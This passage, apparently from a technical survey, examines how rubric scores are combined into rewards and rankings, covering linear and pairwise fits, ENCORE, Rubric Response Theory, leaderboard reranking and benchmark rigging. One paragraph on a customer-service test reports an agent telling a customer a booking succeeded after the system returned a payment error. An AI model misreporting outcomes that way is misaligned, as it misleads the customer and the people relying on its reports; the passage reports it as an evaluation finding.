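Here are four possible targets for the same five-criterion rubric, with the same verdicts:

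| The target pays for | Share a linear fit explains |
|---|---|
| The fraction of criteria met | 100% |
| Meeting at least three | 70% |
| Meeting at least four | 51% |
| Meeting all five | 16% |

Every row uses the same rubric, and the verdicts completely determine the target. A poor linear fit is therefore not enough to show that a rubric leaves something out, and a good fit may only mean that the target is nearly additive.

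The mix of responses matters too. If each criterion holds with probability $q$ instead of one half, the explained share for the all-or-nothing target becomes

$$\frac{n\,q^{\,n-1}(1-q)}{1-q^{\,n}}$$

At $q = 0.9$ and $n = 5$ this is 80%, because most failing responses miss only one criterion. The same class of formula can therefore fit poorly on weak systems and fairly well on strong ones.

Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, found a similar effect in a grid world, a toy environment where an agent moves between squares, in this case 104 of them. They approximated reward functions with weighted sums of patterns that vary gradually across the grid. With the same number of patterns, they approximated rewards that changed gradually from square to square with much smaller errors than noisier rewards.

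Their patterns are not rubric criteria, but the same idea of smoothness applies directly to rubrics. Sets of verdicts form a network when each set is linked to those that differ from it in one verdict. With verdicts coded as +1 and −1, the smoothest patterns on this network are the constant and the individual criteria, followed by products of two criteria, then products of three. When all sets of verdicts are equally common, a rubric-linear fit therefore keeps only the smoothest part of the target. It loses most of an all-or-nothing target, which is flat except for a jump at a single point.

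### Squared error or pairwise loss

A pointwise loss compares each response's score with its target. Squared error is the usual choice. A pairwise loss compares two responses to the same prompt, and it is the natural choice when the data are preferences. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard one for preferences, gives the probability that response A beats response B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(A)-f(B))}}$$

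The fit then makes the observed preferences as probable as possible.

Matching the order of target scores is easier than matching their values. No weighted sum can match the scores the refusal rule assigns, because a judgmental phrase lowers the score of a safe response by a point but doesn't change the score of a response that already contains disallowed content. But with a large enough penalty for disallowed content, a weighted sum correctly orders any two responses with different target scores.

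This may be enough for choosing the best of several responses, but not for ranking systems. In the refund example, the linear fit never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt. It gives 0.75 to a response that meets both criteria and less to all others. It still wrongly puts P ahead of Q, because a system's average reward also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. Pairwise accuracy is perfect here, so a developer who checks only that would miss the ranking error.

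Pairwise losses have an advantage over pointwise losses when the target contains a component that depends only on the prompt. Suppose raters add 0.5 to every response on an easy topic, and meeting a certain criterion is truly worth 0.2. A quarter of responses on the easy topic meet the criterion, as do three quarters of responses on an equally common hard topic. With a baseline of 0, responses that meet the criterion average 0.325 across both topics and the others average 0.375, so a pointwise fit would give this helpful criterion a weight of −0.05. Comparing responses within each prompt cancels the added 0.5 and recovers the correct weight of 0.2.

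*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this tradeoff for squared losses. The pointwise method fits the numerical rewards themselves, and the pairwise method fits the difference between two responses' rewards. For a finite list of candidate formulas, the paper's error bound for the pointwise method includes a term for the prompt effect that does not shrink with more data, while the bound for the pairwise method has no such term. For linear formulas, neither method is always better. Taking differences removes the bias but can increase the variance, depending on how much the inputs differ between responses to the same prompt.

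That variance could be large on rubric data. When Yazdani and colleagues judged groups of responses to the same prompt, between 52% and 81% of criteria had the same verdict for every response in the group. Those criteria contribute nothing to a pairwise fit. If all systems answer the same prompts, a prompt effect also adds the same amount to every system's average, so it affects the ranking only by distorting the weights.

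In one experiment, changing the rubric's text instead of the formula affected ranking order and absolute error differently. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, RubricForge. A language model judges records of agents' work with a general rubric, then sees the cases it got wrong along with the true outcomes and proposes a revised rubric. The method keeps the version that agrees best with the outcomes on separate validation cases and freezes it.

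On 56 runs of a simulated shopping task with graded outcomes, the revised rubric ranked runs slightly better than the original, with a Spearman correlation of 0.410 against 0.370, though a gap of 0.04 is small for 56 runs. Its mean absolute error was larger, at 0.336 against 0.288, and this difference was statistically significant. Quinn and colleagues attribute the larger error to the revised rubric's more decisive scores, often 0.2 or 1.0, which separate good runs from bad ones but fall further from intermediate outcomes.

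In a customer-service test, the revised rubric wrongly passed 6 of 52 failed runs, compared with 9 for the original. In one of the three additional failures it caught, the agent had told the customer that the booking succeeded after the booking system returned an error about the payment amount. Quinn and colleagues say the revised rubric over-credits about half as often, but the reduction from 9 to 6 is only a third. Agreement with the true outcomes rose from 65% to 77% on the 26 validation cases used to select the rubric, but only from 73% to 77% on the 62 test cases. The test improvement was not significant, and 77% is below the 84% agreement that failing every run would have achieved.

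### Flexible formulas on real data

Direct comparisons of formula classes disagree. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) predicted preferences from a bank of criterion scores and fitted every class on identical splits of the data. It started with a linear formula, then added a curve for each criterion, then pairwise interactions through shallow decision trees, and finally deeper trees and other flexible methods. Adding curves changed the result by 0.002, 0.000 and −0.004 in the three reported comparisons. Pairwise interactions added 0.001 or 0.002 each time. The deeper trees and other flexible methods added at most 0.002 and in one case lowered the result by 0.012.

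If a model that reads the full text still predicts better than the best of these formulas, the gap probably comes from something the criteria do not cover. A linear fit alone would support a weaker conclusion, because it could miss a target like the one in the refund example, which the flexible formulas could have picked up.

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) reached the opposite result with 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The target was each reviewer's overall rating, and the inputs were that reviewer's scores on individual criteria. The method can fit any function that never falls when a criterion score rises, with a penalty for departing from a linear formula. Held-out error was lowest with no penalty and highest with an infinite penalty, which forces the function to be linear. The value of a higher score on one criterion also depended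 substantially on the other scores.

These results are compatible. Reviewers assign the overall rating themselves and may well treat a serious flaw as decisive, whatever the other scores. Tens of thousands of reviews that share a form provide enough data to detect this pattern. The worst of the fits tried may also be only slightly worse than the others.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) combined scores from ten judges on 2,000 samples, and two learned formulas explained more of the variance in preferences than fixed rules did. The comparison leaves out the rubric-linear class, because its linear regressions took as input only the average of the ten scores or the single best judge's score. They could rescale those numbers but not weight the judges differently. Much of the gain might therefore come from unequal weights rather than from more flexible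 formulas.

A sensible default is to start with a formula that is linear in the rubric scores and keep a more flexible one only if it predicts better on held-out prompts and systems. If the developer already knows that some criteria are jointly necessary, building that into the formula is safer than relying on the data to include enough cases to learn it from.

### ENCORE: weights from the spread of ratings

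In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set linear weights without fitting them to preferences. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and measured how often each rule's ratings favored the response that people preferred. Rules with more evenly spread ratings were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other.

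The measure of spread is entropy, $H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$, where $p_v$ is the share of responses that receive rating $v$. It is 0 if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Each rule's weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

with $\tau$ set to 2. A very large $\tau$ would make the weights equal, and a very small one would give nearly all the weight to the rule with the lowest entropy.

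Their theoretical argument uses the Bradley-Terry loss. For one pair, let $d_k$ be the preferred response's rating on rule $k$ minus the other response's rating, and let $M = \sum_k w_k d_k$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w_k$ is $-d_k/(1+e^M)$. If a rule favors the preferred response no more often than the other, its $d_k$ and the derivative both average about zero, so a weight that starts near zero stays there.

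This shows that fitting would ignore an uninformative rule, but a rule with high entropy can still be informative. Suppose one rule gives half the responses 0 and half 1, and agrees with people every time. Its entropy is 0.69. A second rule that gives every response the same rating has an entropy of 0, so ENCORE gives the second rule 1.41 times as much weight, although its ratings can't show which response is better. The method relies on the correlation found in these datasets, so a developer should check that it holds before using the weights elsewhere.

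ENCORE scored 88.5% on the safety tasks of RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the right response. Equal weights scored 85.5%, random weights 84.2% and a mixture-of-experts gating network 86.0%. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With another base model, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%. The gating network was far more flexible and learned from preference data, so its small advantage over equal weights suggests that more flexibility was not the main thing needed to improve on them.

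### Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani and colleagues treat a rubric like an exam. Passing a hard question is stronger evidence of a student's ability than passing an easy one, and some questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, uses the verdicts to estimate a single underlying quality for each response and takes that estimate as the reward. It defines quality as whatever best explains why some responses meet more criteria than others, without using an outside target.

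Let $z$ be a response's quality. Criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which is always positive. The probability that the response meets the criterion is

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A response whose quality equals the difficulty has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and a higher discrimination makes the curve steeper. The model assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known. It also assumes that qualities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ before anyone sees the verdicts.

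If $G_j$ is 1 for a met criterion and 0 for an unmet one, the reward is the most probable quality given all the verdicts:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_j \Big(G_j \ln P_j(z) + (1-G_j)\ln\big(1-P_j(z)\big)\Big) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

This expression always has a single peak, so a simple search finds it. Meeting an additional criterion always raises the reward.

Take a rubric with two criteria of equal weight, one of ordinary difficulty ($b = 0$) and one that is hard ($b = 2$), with both discriminations and $\sigma$ equal to 1:

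| Criteria met | Share of points | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.52 |
| Ordinary one only | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Hard one only | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Both | 1 | 1.39 |

The points cannot separate the two middle rows. The model can, because meeting the hard criterion is unexpected and failing it is not.

The choice of curve affects how responses are ranked. With a logistic curve instead of $\Phi$, the estimate is an increasing function of a weighted sum, the total discrimination of the criteria a response meets, so difficulty cannot change the order of responses. With $\Phi$, a verdict counts for more when the criterion is very hard or very easy for a response of that quality. In theory, a surprising verdict can then have an unlimited effect, so a judge's mistake on an easy criterion could badly distort the estimate.

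The model does not solve the refund problem. If the target requires both criteria, a system that always meets exactly one should score 0, but under this model it averages 0.43 or 0.62. A system that meets both on 40% of prompts and neither on the rest averages about 0.25, so it ranks below the first system, as it did under the linear fit.

#### Training with the estimated quality

Because each prompt has its own rubric, Yazdani and colleagues cannot estimate difficulty from past results on the same criterion. They train a small network to predict difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion. Each training step then works as follows:

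1. The model being trained writes eight responses to each of 32 prompts, and GPT-5.5 gives a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion.
2. The network predicts the difficulty and discrimination of each criterion.
3. The algorithm finds the most probable quality of each response and uses it as the reward to update the model.
4. Holding those qualities fixed, it adjusts the network so that its predicted pass rates match the new verdicts more closely.

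The network's predicted difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.48 with the observed ones, so the text helps predict difficulty but is far from enough on its own.

The same model can be used to choose which criteria to judge. A verdict gives the most information about quality when the response has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and it gives more when the criterion has high discrimination. Yazdani and colleagues trained a model while judging only half the criteria, chosen this way, and its average score was within 0.1 points of the score from ordinary training with every criterion judged.

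With full judging, Qwen3.5-4B met an average of 1.7 percentage points more criteria across four datasets than it did after training on the usual weighted score. The difference was close to zero for two other models, at −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the 1.7 points could be luck.

Another test hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. Across all criteria, the model ranked a met verdict above an unmet one 79.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the plain average of the other verdicts. But much of this result comes from estimating which criteria are hard. When the test compared responses on a single criterion, which is the comparison that matters most for ranking them, both methods scored 65.8%.

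In practice, the $\Phi$ curve may affect the order of responses mostly by breaking ties. When Yazdani and colleagues set all discriminations to 1, the curve separated 83.3% of the response pairs with equal counts on a medical dataset and 39.3% on a science one. It never reversed a pair with different counts.

The method handles some kinds of judge error better than others. When random mistakes affected only 30% of the criteria, its training signal stayed closer to the error-free signal than a simple count's did in all 19 settings tested. But the method did worse than the count in all 19 when the judge was too lenient toward longer responses. This leniency raises a response's scores on many criteria at once, which the model treats as a sign of quality.

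#### Scoring with random halves of a rubric

Someone else writing a rubric for the same prompt might have chosen different criteria. To see how much this could matter, Yazdani and colleagues split each prompt's criteria at random into two halves, ranked the responses separately with each half and computed Kendall's tau between the two rankings:

| Dataset | Rubric points | Rubric Response Theory |
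|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.266 | 0.271 |
| Science | 0.215 | 0.251 |
| RaR Science | 0.124 | 0.275 |
| RubricBench | 0.251 | 0.275 |

The estimated quality was more stable on every dataset, though only slightly on the medical one. Ties probably explain part of the large gain on RaR Science, because points produced many ties on that dataset and the test assigns a correlation of zero when all the responses tie. The responses also came from models trained with the new reward, which may have improved that reward's results.

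All eight correlations are low. Without ties, a tau of 0.27 would mean that the two halves rank about 64% of response pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Half a rubric is a noisier measure than a whole one, but under either formula the order of the responses depended heavily on which criteria were in the half used to score them.

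## How often published rankings change with the rule

Published leaderboards rank dozens of systems, and several research groups have reranked those systems using other formulas for combining scores. The order hardly changed when the new formula was another kind of average, but it changed much more when the formula scored each system by its weakest result.

### Replacing one average with another

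*ATLAS*, the long-context benchmark, groups whole tasks into three categories (basic operations such as retrieval, practical applications, and broader reasoning over documents) and takes the harmonic mean of the category scores. For inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, or word fragments, the arithmetic mean ranks the 26 models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.995 between the two rankings. It reverses the order of 4 of the 325 pairs of models, and no model moves more than three places. The geometric mean reverses 2 pairs, and its ranking has a correlation of 0.998 with the harmonic mean's. For inputs of up to a million tokens, both correlations are at least 0.997 and no model moves more than one place.

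*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the check closest to rubric scoring. It tested 13 models on 800 financial questions that require looking up data with software tools. Each model's overall score is the plain mean of nine metrics, of which six are a judge's ratings against written rubrics and three are automatic measures such as the absence of duplicate tool calls. The paper also ranked the models with each metric left out in turn, with the automatic and judged metrics given equal total weight, and with the median in place of the mean. Each of these rankings had a Kendall's tau of at least 0.974 with the original, so at most one of the 78 pairs of models flipped. Using the median flipped Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose original scores were 0.589 and 0.585. Changing the judge flipped two pairs.

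*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) ranks ten prompting strategies, not models. Its score is the harmonic mean of two composite metrics, one for moral judgment and one for safety, which here means refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The paper also tries the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and a version of the score that gives less weight to a task on which most scores were already high. No strategy moved more than one place.

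Thomas and colleagues' model ranking was more sensitive to the weights. The standard formula gives safety half the weight. When they raised that weight from 20% to 80%, Claude Sonnet-4, which had the second-best score for moral judgment and the worst for safety, fell from second to last of four models. With equal weights, the three models behind GPT-4.1 scored within 0.025 of each other, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

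### Scoring by the weakest result

Ranking models by their lowest category score changes the *ATLAS* ranking more than any other rule in that comparison. At 128,000 tokens, the resulting ranking has a correlation of 0.945 with the official one. Claude-Opus-4.5, whose category scores are nearly equal (69.1, 69.5 and 71.0), rises from tenth place to third. GPT-5.5, which scores 89.4, 65.7 and 72.5, falls from third to seventh.

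Cao and colleagues did not test the minimum, but their published averages show what it would do. GPT-5.4 would move from third to first, because its lowest score on the nine metrics is 0.578. Claude-Opus-4.6 has the highest mean, 0.788 against 0.737 for GPT-5.4, but its lowest score is 0.530. The Spearman correlation with the original ranking would be about 0.93. Claude's weakest metric is the factual correctness of the final answer, which many users would care about most. On that metric alone, GPT-5.4 also comes first and OSS-120B rises from eleventh to sixth. (These comparisons use each model's averages over all questions, not its scores on each question.)

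*Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026), which argues that averages hide serious weaknesses, reports the largest shifts. It reranks the models on two public leaderboards from HELM, a Stanford project that evaluates language models on many tasks, by each model's lowest task score. On HELM Capabilities, which has 22 models and five tasks, the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by mean score was 0.87, and the largest shift was eight places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth to twelfth because it scored 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. On HELM Lite, which has 54 models and ten tasks, the correlation was 0.89, but one model moved 21 places and no model was in the top five of both rankings.

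Gilda and Gilda's comparison of average and minimum scores probably overstates how much the models' strengths differ, because it takes the minimum of raw scores from tasks that use different scales. The leading models on HELM Lite scored about 0.96 on school mathematics but only 0.26 on translation. The translation score is BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, so even a good translation can score low. For these models, the minimum is therefore mostly the translation score, and the comparison is largely between an average of ten tasks and translation alone. Putting the tasks on a common scale first would have been a fairer test.

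Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, found an even lower correlation in a different setting. They measured the internal activity of eight models on prompts cut to several lengths, then combined the results across lengths into one score per measure. For effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a model's internal representations use, they normally take the maximum. The mean and median ranked the models similarly, but the ranking from the minimum had a correlation of −0.31 with the ranking from the maximum. For participation ratio, a related measure, the correlation was 0.64. Replacing a maximum with a minimum is about as drastic as a rule change can be, and with only eight models, −0.31 is hard to distinguish from no relationship.

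This table compares the checks. For the two that report only the flipped pairs or the new order, the Spearman correlation follows from those.

| Source | What the rule combines | Systems | New rule | Spearman correlation | Largest shift in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ATLAS*, to 128,000 tokens | Groups of tasks | 26 models | Arithmetic mean | 0.995 | 3 |
| *ATLAS*, to 128,000 tokens | Groups of tasks | 26 models | Minimum | 0.945 | 7 |
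| *ATLAS*, to 1 million tokens | Groups of tasks | 26 models | Minimum | 0.988 | 2 |
| Cao and colleagues | Rubric ratings and automatic metrics | 13 models | Median | 0.995 | 1 |
| Thomas and colleagues | Two composite metrics | 10 prompting strategies | Arithmetic mean | 0.988 | 1 |
| Gilda and Gilda, HELM Capabilities | Whole tasks | 22 models | Minimum | 0.87 | 8 |
| Gilda and Gilda, HELM Lite | Whole tasks | 54 models | Minimum | 0.89 | 21 |
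| Chakraborty and colleagues, effective rank | One measure at several prompt lengths | 8 models | Minimum | −0.31 | Not reported |

### Why most pairs keep their order

Psychologists studied a similar question in the 1970s when predicting outcomes from several test scores. Howard Wainer argued in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) that equal weights usually predict almost as well as the best-fitting ones if every variable points in the right direction. Robyn Dawes made a related case in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He described studies, including one on graduate students' grades, in which equally weighted sums predicted better than expert judges did.

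Correlation between the criteria is a large part of the reason. Suppose $n$ criteria have the same spread across systems and every pair of them has correlation $r$. Compare an equally weighted total with one that uses weights $w_i$ summing to 1. The correlation between the two totals is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r + (1-r)/n}{r + (1-r)\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

When one of five criteria gets half the weight and the other four share the rest equally, the total has a correlation of 0.80 with the equally weighted total if the criteria are uncorrelated. If each pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.64, the two totals have a correlation of 0.97. The value 0.64 is realistic because it is the average rank correlation between the seven abilities that *ATLAS* measures at different input lengths.

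The formula covers only weighted sums, but the geometric and harmonic means usually stay close to the arithmetic mean too. If a system's scores have mean $m$ and variance $v$, and do not vary too widely, its harmonic mean is roughly $m - v/m$ and its geometric mean roughly $m - v/(2m)$. Scores of 80, 70 and 60 have a harmonic mean of 69.0, only one point below their arithmetic mean, while their minimum is ten points below it. The same thing happens with GPT-5.5 and Claude-Opus-4.5:

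| Rule | GPT-5.5 | Claude-Opus-4.5 | GPT-5.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 75.9 | 69.9 | 6.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 74.6 | 69.9 | 4.7 |
| Minimum | 65.7 | 69.1 | −3.4 |

In the ranking at 128,000 tokens, one model leads the other in all three categories in 237 of the 325 pairs, so none of these rules could flip those pairs. Of the 88 pairs that could flip, the arithmetic mean flips 4 and the minimum flips 31, or about a third.

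Rankings also tend to change less when systems' scores are farther apart. In *ATLAS*, the official scores of the ten best models span 8 points at 128,000 tokens, and the largest shift when the minimum is used instead is seven places. At a million tokens, where long inputs hurt some models much more than others, the scores span 16 points and the largest shift is two places. A system with very uneven scores can keep its place if no other system has a similar total. In the comparison of prompting strategies, Thought Experiment scored 0.136 on moral judgment and 0.647 on safety. Switching from the harmonic to the arithmetic mean raised its total from 0.224 to 0.392, but it stayed ninth because the strategy in eighth place had 0.541.

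A leaderboard's order is most likely to change when closely matched systems have different strengths and the new rule penalizes weaknesses much more heavily than the old one. Closely matched systems are common at the top of a leaderboard, where readers care most about the order.

### What a rank correlation leaves out

A rank correlation describes the whole list, so it can stay close to 1 even when the winner changes. If two neighbors swap places in a ranking of $n$ systems, Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings is $12/(n(n^2-1))$ below 1, whether the two are first and second or last and second to last. With 26 systems, the difference is 0.0007. With 54 systems, as on HELM Lite, the top five could trade places with the next five and the correlation would still be 0.990.

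*ATLAS* provides a clear example. At a million tokens, the minimum has a correlation of 0.988 with the official ranking but produces a different winner. Claude-Opus-4.6 leads Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview by 70.5 to 68.5 under the harmonic mean and trails it by 64.0 to 66.3 under the minimum. At 128,000 tokens the correlation is lower, at 0.945, yet Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview comes first and Claude-Opus-4.6 second under both rules. A reader who looked only at the correlations would think the first place was safer in the wrong one of these two rankings. (Neither lead at a million tokens is large, since the scores involved have 95% margins of error of 1.4 to 2.4 points.)

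Changing the range of input lengths has a similar effect. The official rankings for the two ranges have a correlation of 0.976, but they have different winners, and GPT-5.2 drops from fourth to eighth. The two HELM leaderboards also show that correlation can miss changes at the top. HELM Lite has a higher correlation than HELM Capabilities, 0.89 against 0.87, but its top five changed completely, while four of the top five on HELM Capabilities stayed.

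The agreement figure is also inflated because much of it comes from strong models beating weak ones, and those pairs could never have flipped. Among the ten best models at 128,000 tokens, the order of 29 of the 45 pairs depends on the rule, and taking the minimum score reverses 17 of them. Kendall's tau within this group is 0.24, compared with 0.81 for all 26 models.

A high correlation is still useful evidence about trends across many models, such as whether larger models tend to rank higher. But someone choosing between the top two models needs to know whether their order changes with the rule.

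### How hard a leaderboard is to rig

The rule also affects how easily a developer can push a model to first place by training it on the benchmark's own questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat this as a form of election fraud, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. For each model, they calculate the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train it on to put it first. They assume the model then gets a perfect score on those tasks and all other scores stay the same.

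They compared four rules for combining whole tasks. The mean and the median use the scores themselves. Mean win rate uses the share of models that a model equals or beats on each task, averaged over tasks. Pairwise majority requires the winner to equal or beat every rival on at least half the tasks. The data came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. These are the numbers of tasks needed for the median model:

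| Rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean score is easier to rig than the mean win rate because a few very large gains can close the gap. Suppose a model averages 0.65 over 57 subjects and the leader averages 0.80, for a total gap of 57 × 0.15, or 8.55 points. If the model scores 0.40 on its worst subjects, training on each one adds 0.60, so training on 15 of them closes the gap. Now suppose the same model equals or beats half of the 22 models on a typical subject and the leader equals or beats 95%. The total gap in win rate is about 25.7. Training on one subject reduces this gap by at most about 0.55, however low the original score was, so the developer needs to train on about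 47 subjects.

The median model is often far from first place, and a stronger model would need training on fewer tasks to get there. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer would be enough to put 0.98% of models in first place under the mean, 1.04% under the median, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. By this measure, pairwise majority is slightly harder to rig than mean win rate, though the margins of error overlap. On MMLU, training on five subjects would be enough for two models besides the existing leader under the mean, one under the median and none under the other two rules.

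Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to rig is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This offers little practical protection, because standard optimization software found exact answers for both benchmarks. However, the study probably overstates how easy rigging is, because leaked questions may raise a score only partway, and training on them can make a model worse at other tasks.

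Rules that resist rigging have other drawbacks. Under mean win rate, adding or removing a third model can change the order of two others, and small differences in scores can have a large effect. HELM originally used mean win rate because its tasks had different metrics, but HELM Capabilities switched to the mean score in 2025 for these two reasons. Pairwise majority compares two models without regard to the others, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Neither benchmark had such a cycle at the top of its ranking.

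The study did not include the minimum, which ranks each model by its lowest task score. To overtake the best rival under that rule, a developer would only have to train on the tasks where its model scores below the rival's lowest score. For a strong model with one weak subject, that could be a single task.

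## Testing whether a ranking depends on the reward's shape

Anyone with the table of criterion scores behind a leaderboard can find out which parts of its order depend on the formula. Most of the test needs no new responses or judging:

1. Freeze the responses and the criterion scores, so that only the formula can change the ranking.
2. Mark the pairs of systems that dominance settles.
3. Write down a range of weights, aggregation rules and reward maps before looking at any results, then recompute the ranking across that range.
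4. Record where in the range each remaining pair flips.
5. Resample the prompts, keeping every system's response to a prompt together, to see which leads are larger than chance would produce.
6. Repeat the analysis with a second judge and with random halves of the criteria.
7. Compare the result with evidence from outside the rubric, such as blind expert preferences or task success.

Economists and statisticians do much the same with composite indicators, which combine figures such as income and life expectancy into one score per country. In *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (2005), Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola proposed testing how much a country ranking depends on the choices made in building it. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) lists the choices to vary, and most have a counterpart in rubric scoring.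 For example, dropping an indicator corresponds to dropping a criterion, and filling in missing data corresponds to deciding how to score a crashed run.

### Setting the range and finding the flips

Checking for dominance first saves work, because a pair of systems needs no recomputing if one does at least as well as the other on every criterion of every prompt. For other pairs, comparing the sorted combined scores can still show that the order is the same under every reward map, but only for the rule that produced those scores.

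Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, suggest agreeing on the smallest and largest weight that any component could reasonably have. With a plain weighted sum, a system's lead changes linearly with the weights, so the developer only needs to check the corners of the permitted region. If four criteria must each have a weight of at least 0.2, there are four corners, and each gives one criterion 0.4 and the others 0.2. With a curved reward map, checking the corners is no longer enough, and the developer has to check a grid of weights.

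When every prompt has its own rubric, the range can apply to categories of criteria instead. *BankerToolBench* tripled the weight of one category at a time. GPT-5.4 stayed first every time, and no model moved more than one place.

A flip point is more useful than a yes-or-no answer about robustness because readers can compare it with the range of exponents they consider reasonable. In the earlier example of system A (always 0.7) and system B (1.0 or 0.3, equally often), the order flips at an exponent of about 1.53. A developer who considers exponents from 0.5 to 1.5 reasonable will always find A ahead, while one who would go up to 2 will find both orders.

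Foster and colleagues have a similar measure for weights. Let $L$ be a system's lead at the chosen weights and $R$ the largest lead its rival could have at any permitted weights. If we replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the chosen weights with the weights most favorable to the rival, the lead becomes $(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon R$. This stays at or above zero as long as $\varepsilon$ is no larger than

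$$r = \frac{L}{L+R}$$

If no permitted weights favor the rival, $r$ is 100%. In the 2004 Human Development Index, Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia was ahead on all three components, so its $r$ was 100%. Ireland trailed Canada on health, and its $r$ was only 14.3%. The size of a lead is a poor guide to how well it would survive a change in the weights.

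### Separating flips from noise

A system's lead could also come from the particular prompts in the benchmark. The paired bootstrap estimates this uncertainty. It draws $n$ prompts at random from the original $n$, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the lead on that draw:

$$L^{(b)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in I^{(b)}} \big[g(s_{1j}) - g(s_{2j})\big]$$

Here $I^{(b)}$ is the list of prompts in draw $b$, $s_{1j}$ and $s_{2j}$ are the two systems' scores on prompt $j$, and $g$ is the reward map. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the leads form an interval. If the interval includes zero, the data do not show which system is better under that map.

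Both systems must use the same draw. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that separate draws lose the pairing and inflate the variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a typical case in which two models must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison can tell them apart. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging several answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

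Similar prompts should also be resampled together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question and resamples whole questions, because treating the paraphrases as independent would make the interval too narrow.

On the plain scale, A leads B by 0.05 with a standard error of $0.35/\sqrt{n}$, so the 95% interval excludes zero only when $n$ is at least 189 prompts. The flip point is also uncertain, and with 1,000 prompts it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.30 to 1.77.

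The resampling has to cover every map in the range, because a lead can be clear under one map and uncertain under another. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021, *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*) replaced standard search measures with evenly spaced versions. On average, this changed about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

Two systems can differ even when the interval for the difference between their scores includes zero. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests models as assistants in transit kiosks, compared a small model before and after fine-tuning. On 238 cases the gain was 1.97 points, with an interval from −0.17 to 4.16. On all 955 cases the gain was slightly smaller, 1.72 points, but the interval, from 0.72 to 2.74, excluded zero.

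### Changing the judge and the criteria

A second judge can reveal errors that a bootstrap can't, because a bootstrap only resamples the first judge's scores. It helps to rerun the first judge beforehand to see how much its scores vary. *Skill-Use* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow written instructions for a task, scored the same runs three times. Agreement on single runs was moderate (an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 1 is perfect), but only models whose scores were within 0.01 of each other changed places.

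*DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026), which compares interactive data dashboards in pairs, found similar stability across judges. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, agreed with the main one on 81.6% of individual comparisons and put 26 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order. When two judges disagree about a pair of systems, the interval for that disagreement should come from the same resampled prompts for both judges, as in *Scoring What Matters* (2026).

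Splitting the criteria into two halves and ranking the systems on each half tests the rubric. The halves may well disagree about individual responses, but their averages over many prompts should agree more closely. If two systems still change order between halves, it is worth checking whether their order depends on one or two criteria. If it does, someone should decide whether those criteria belong in the rubric and deserve that much influence.

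### Evidence from outside the rubric

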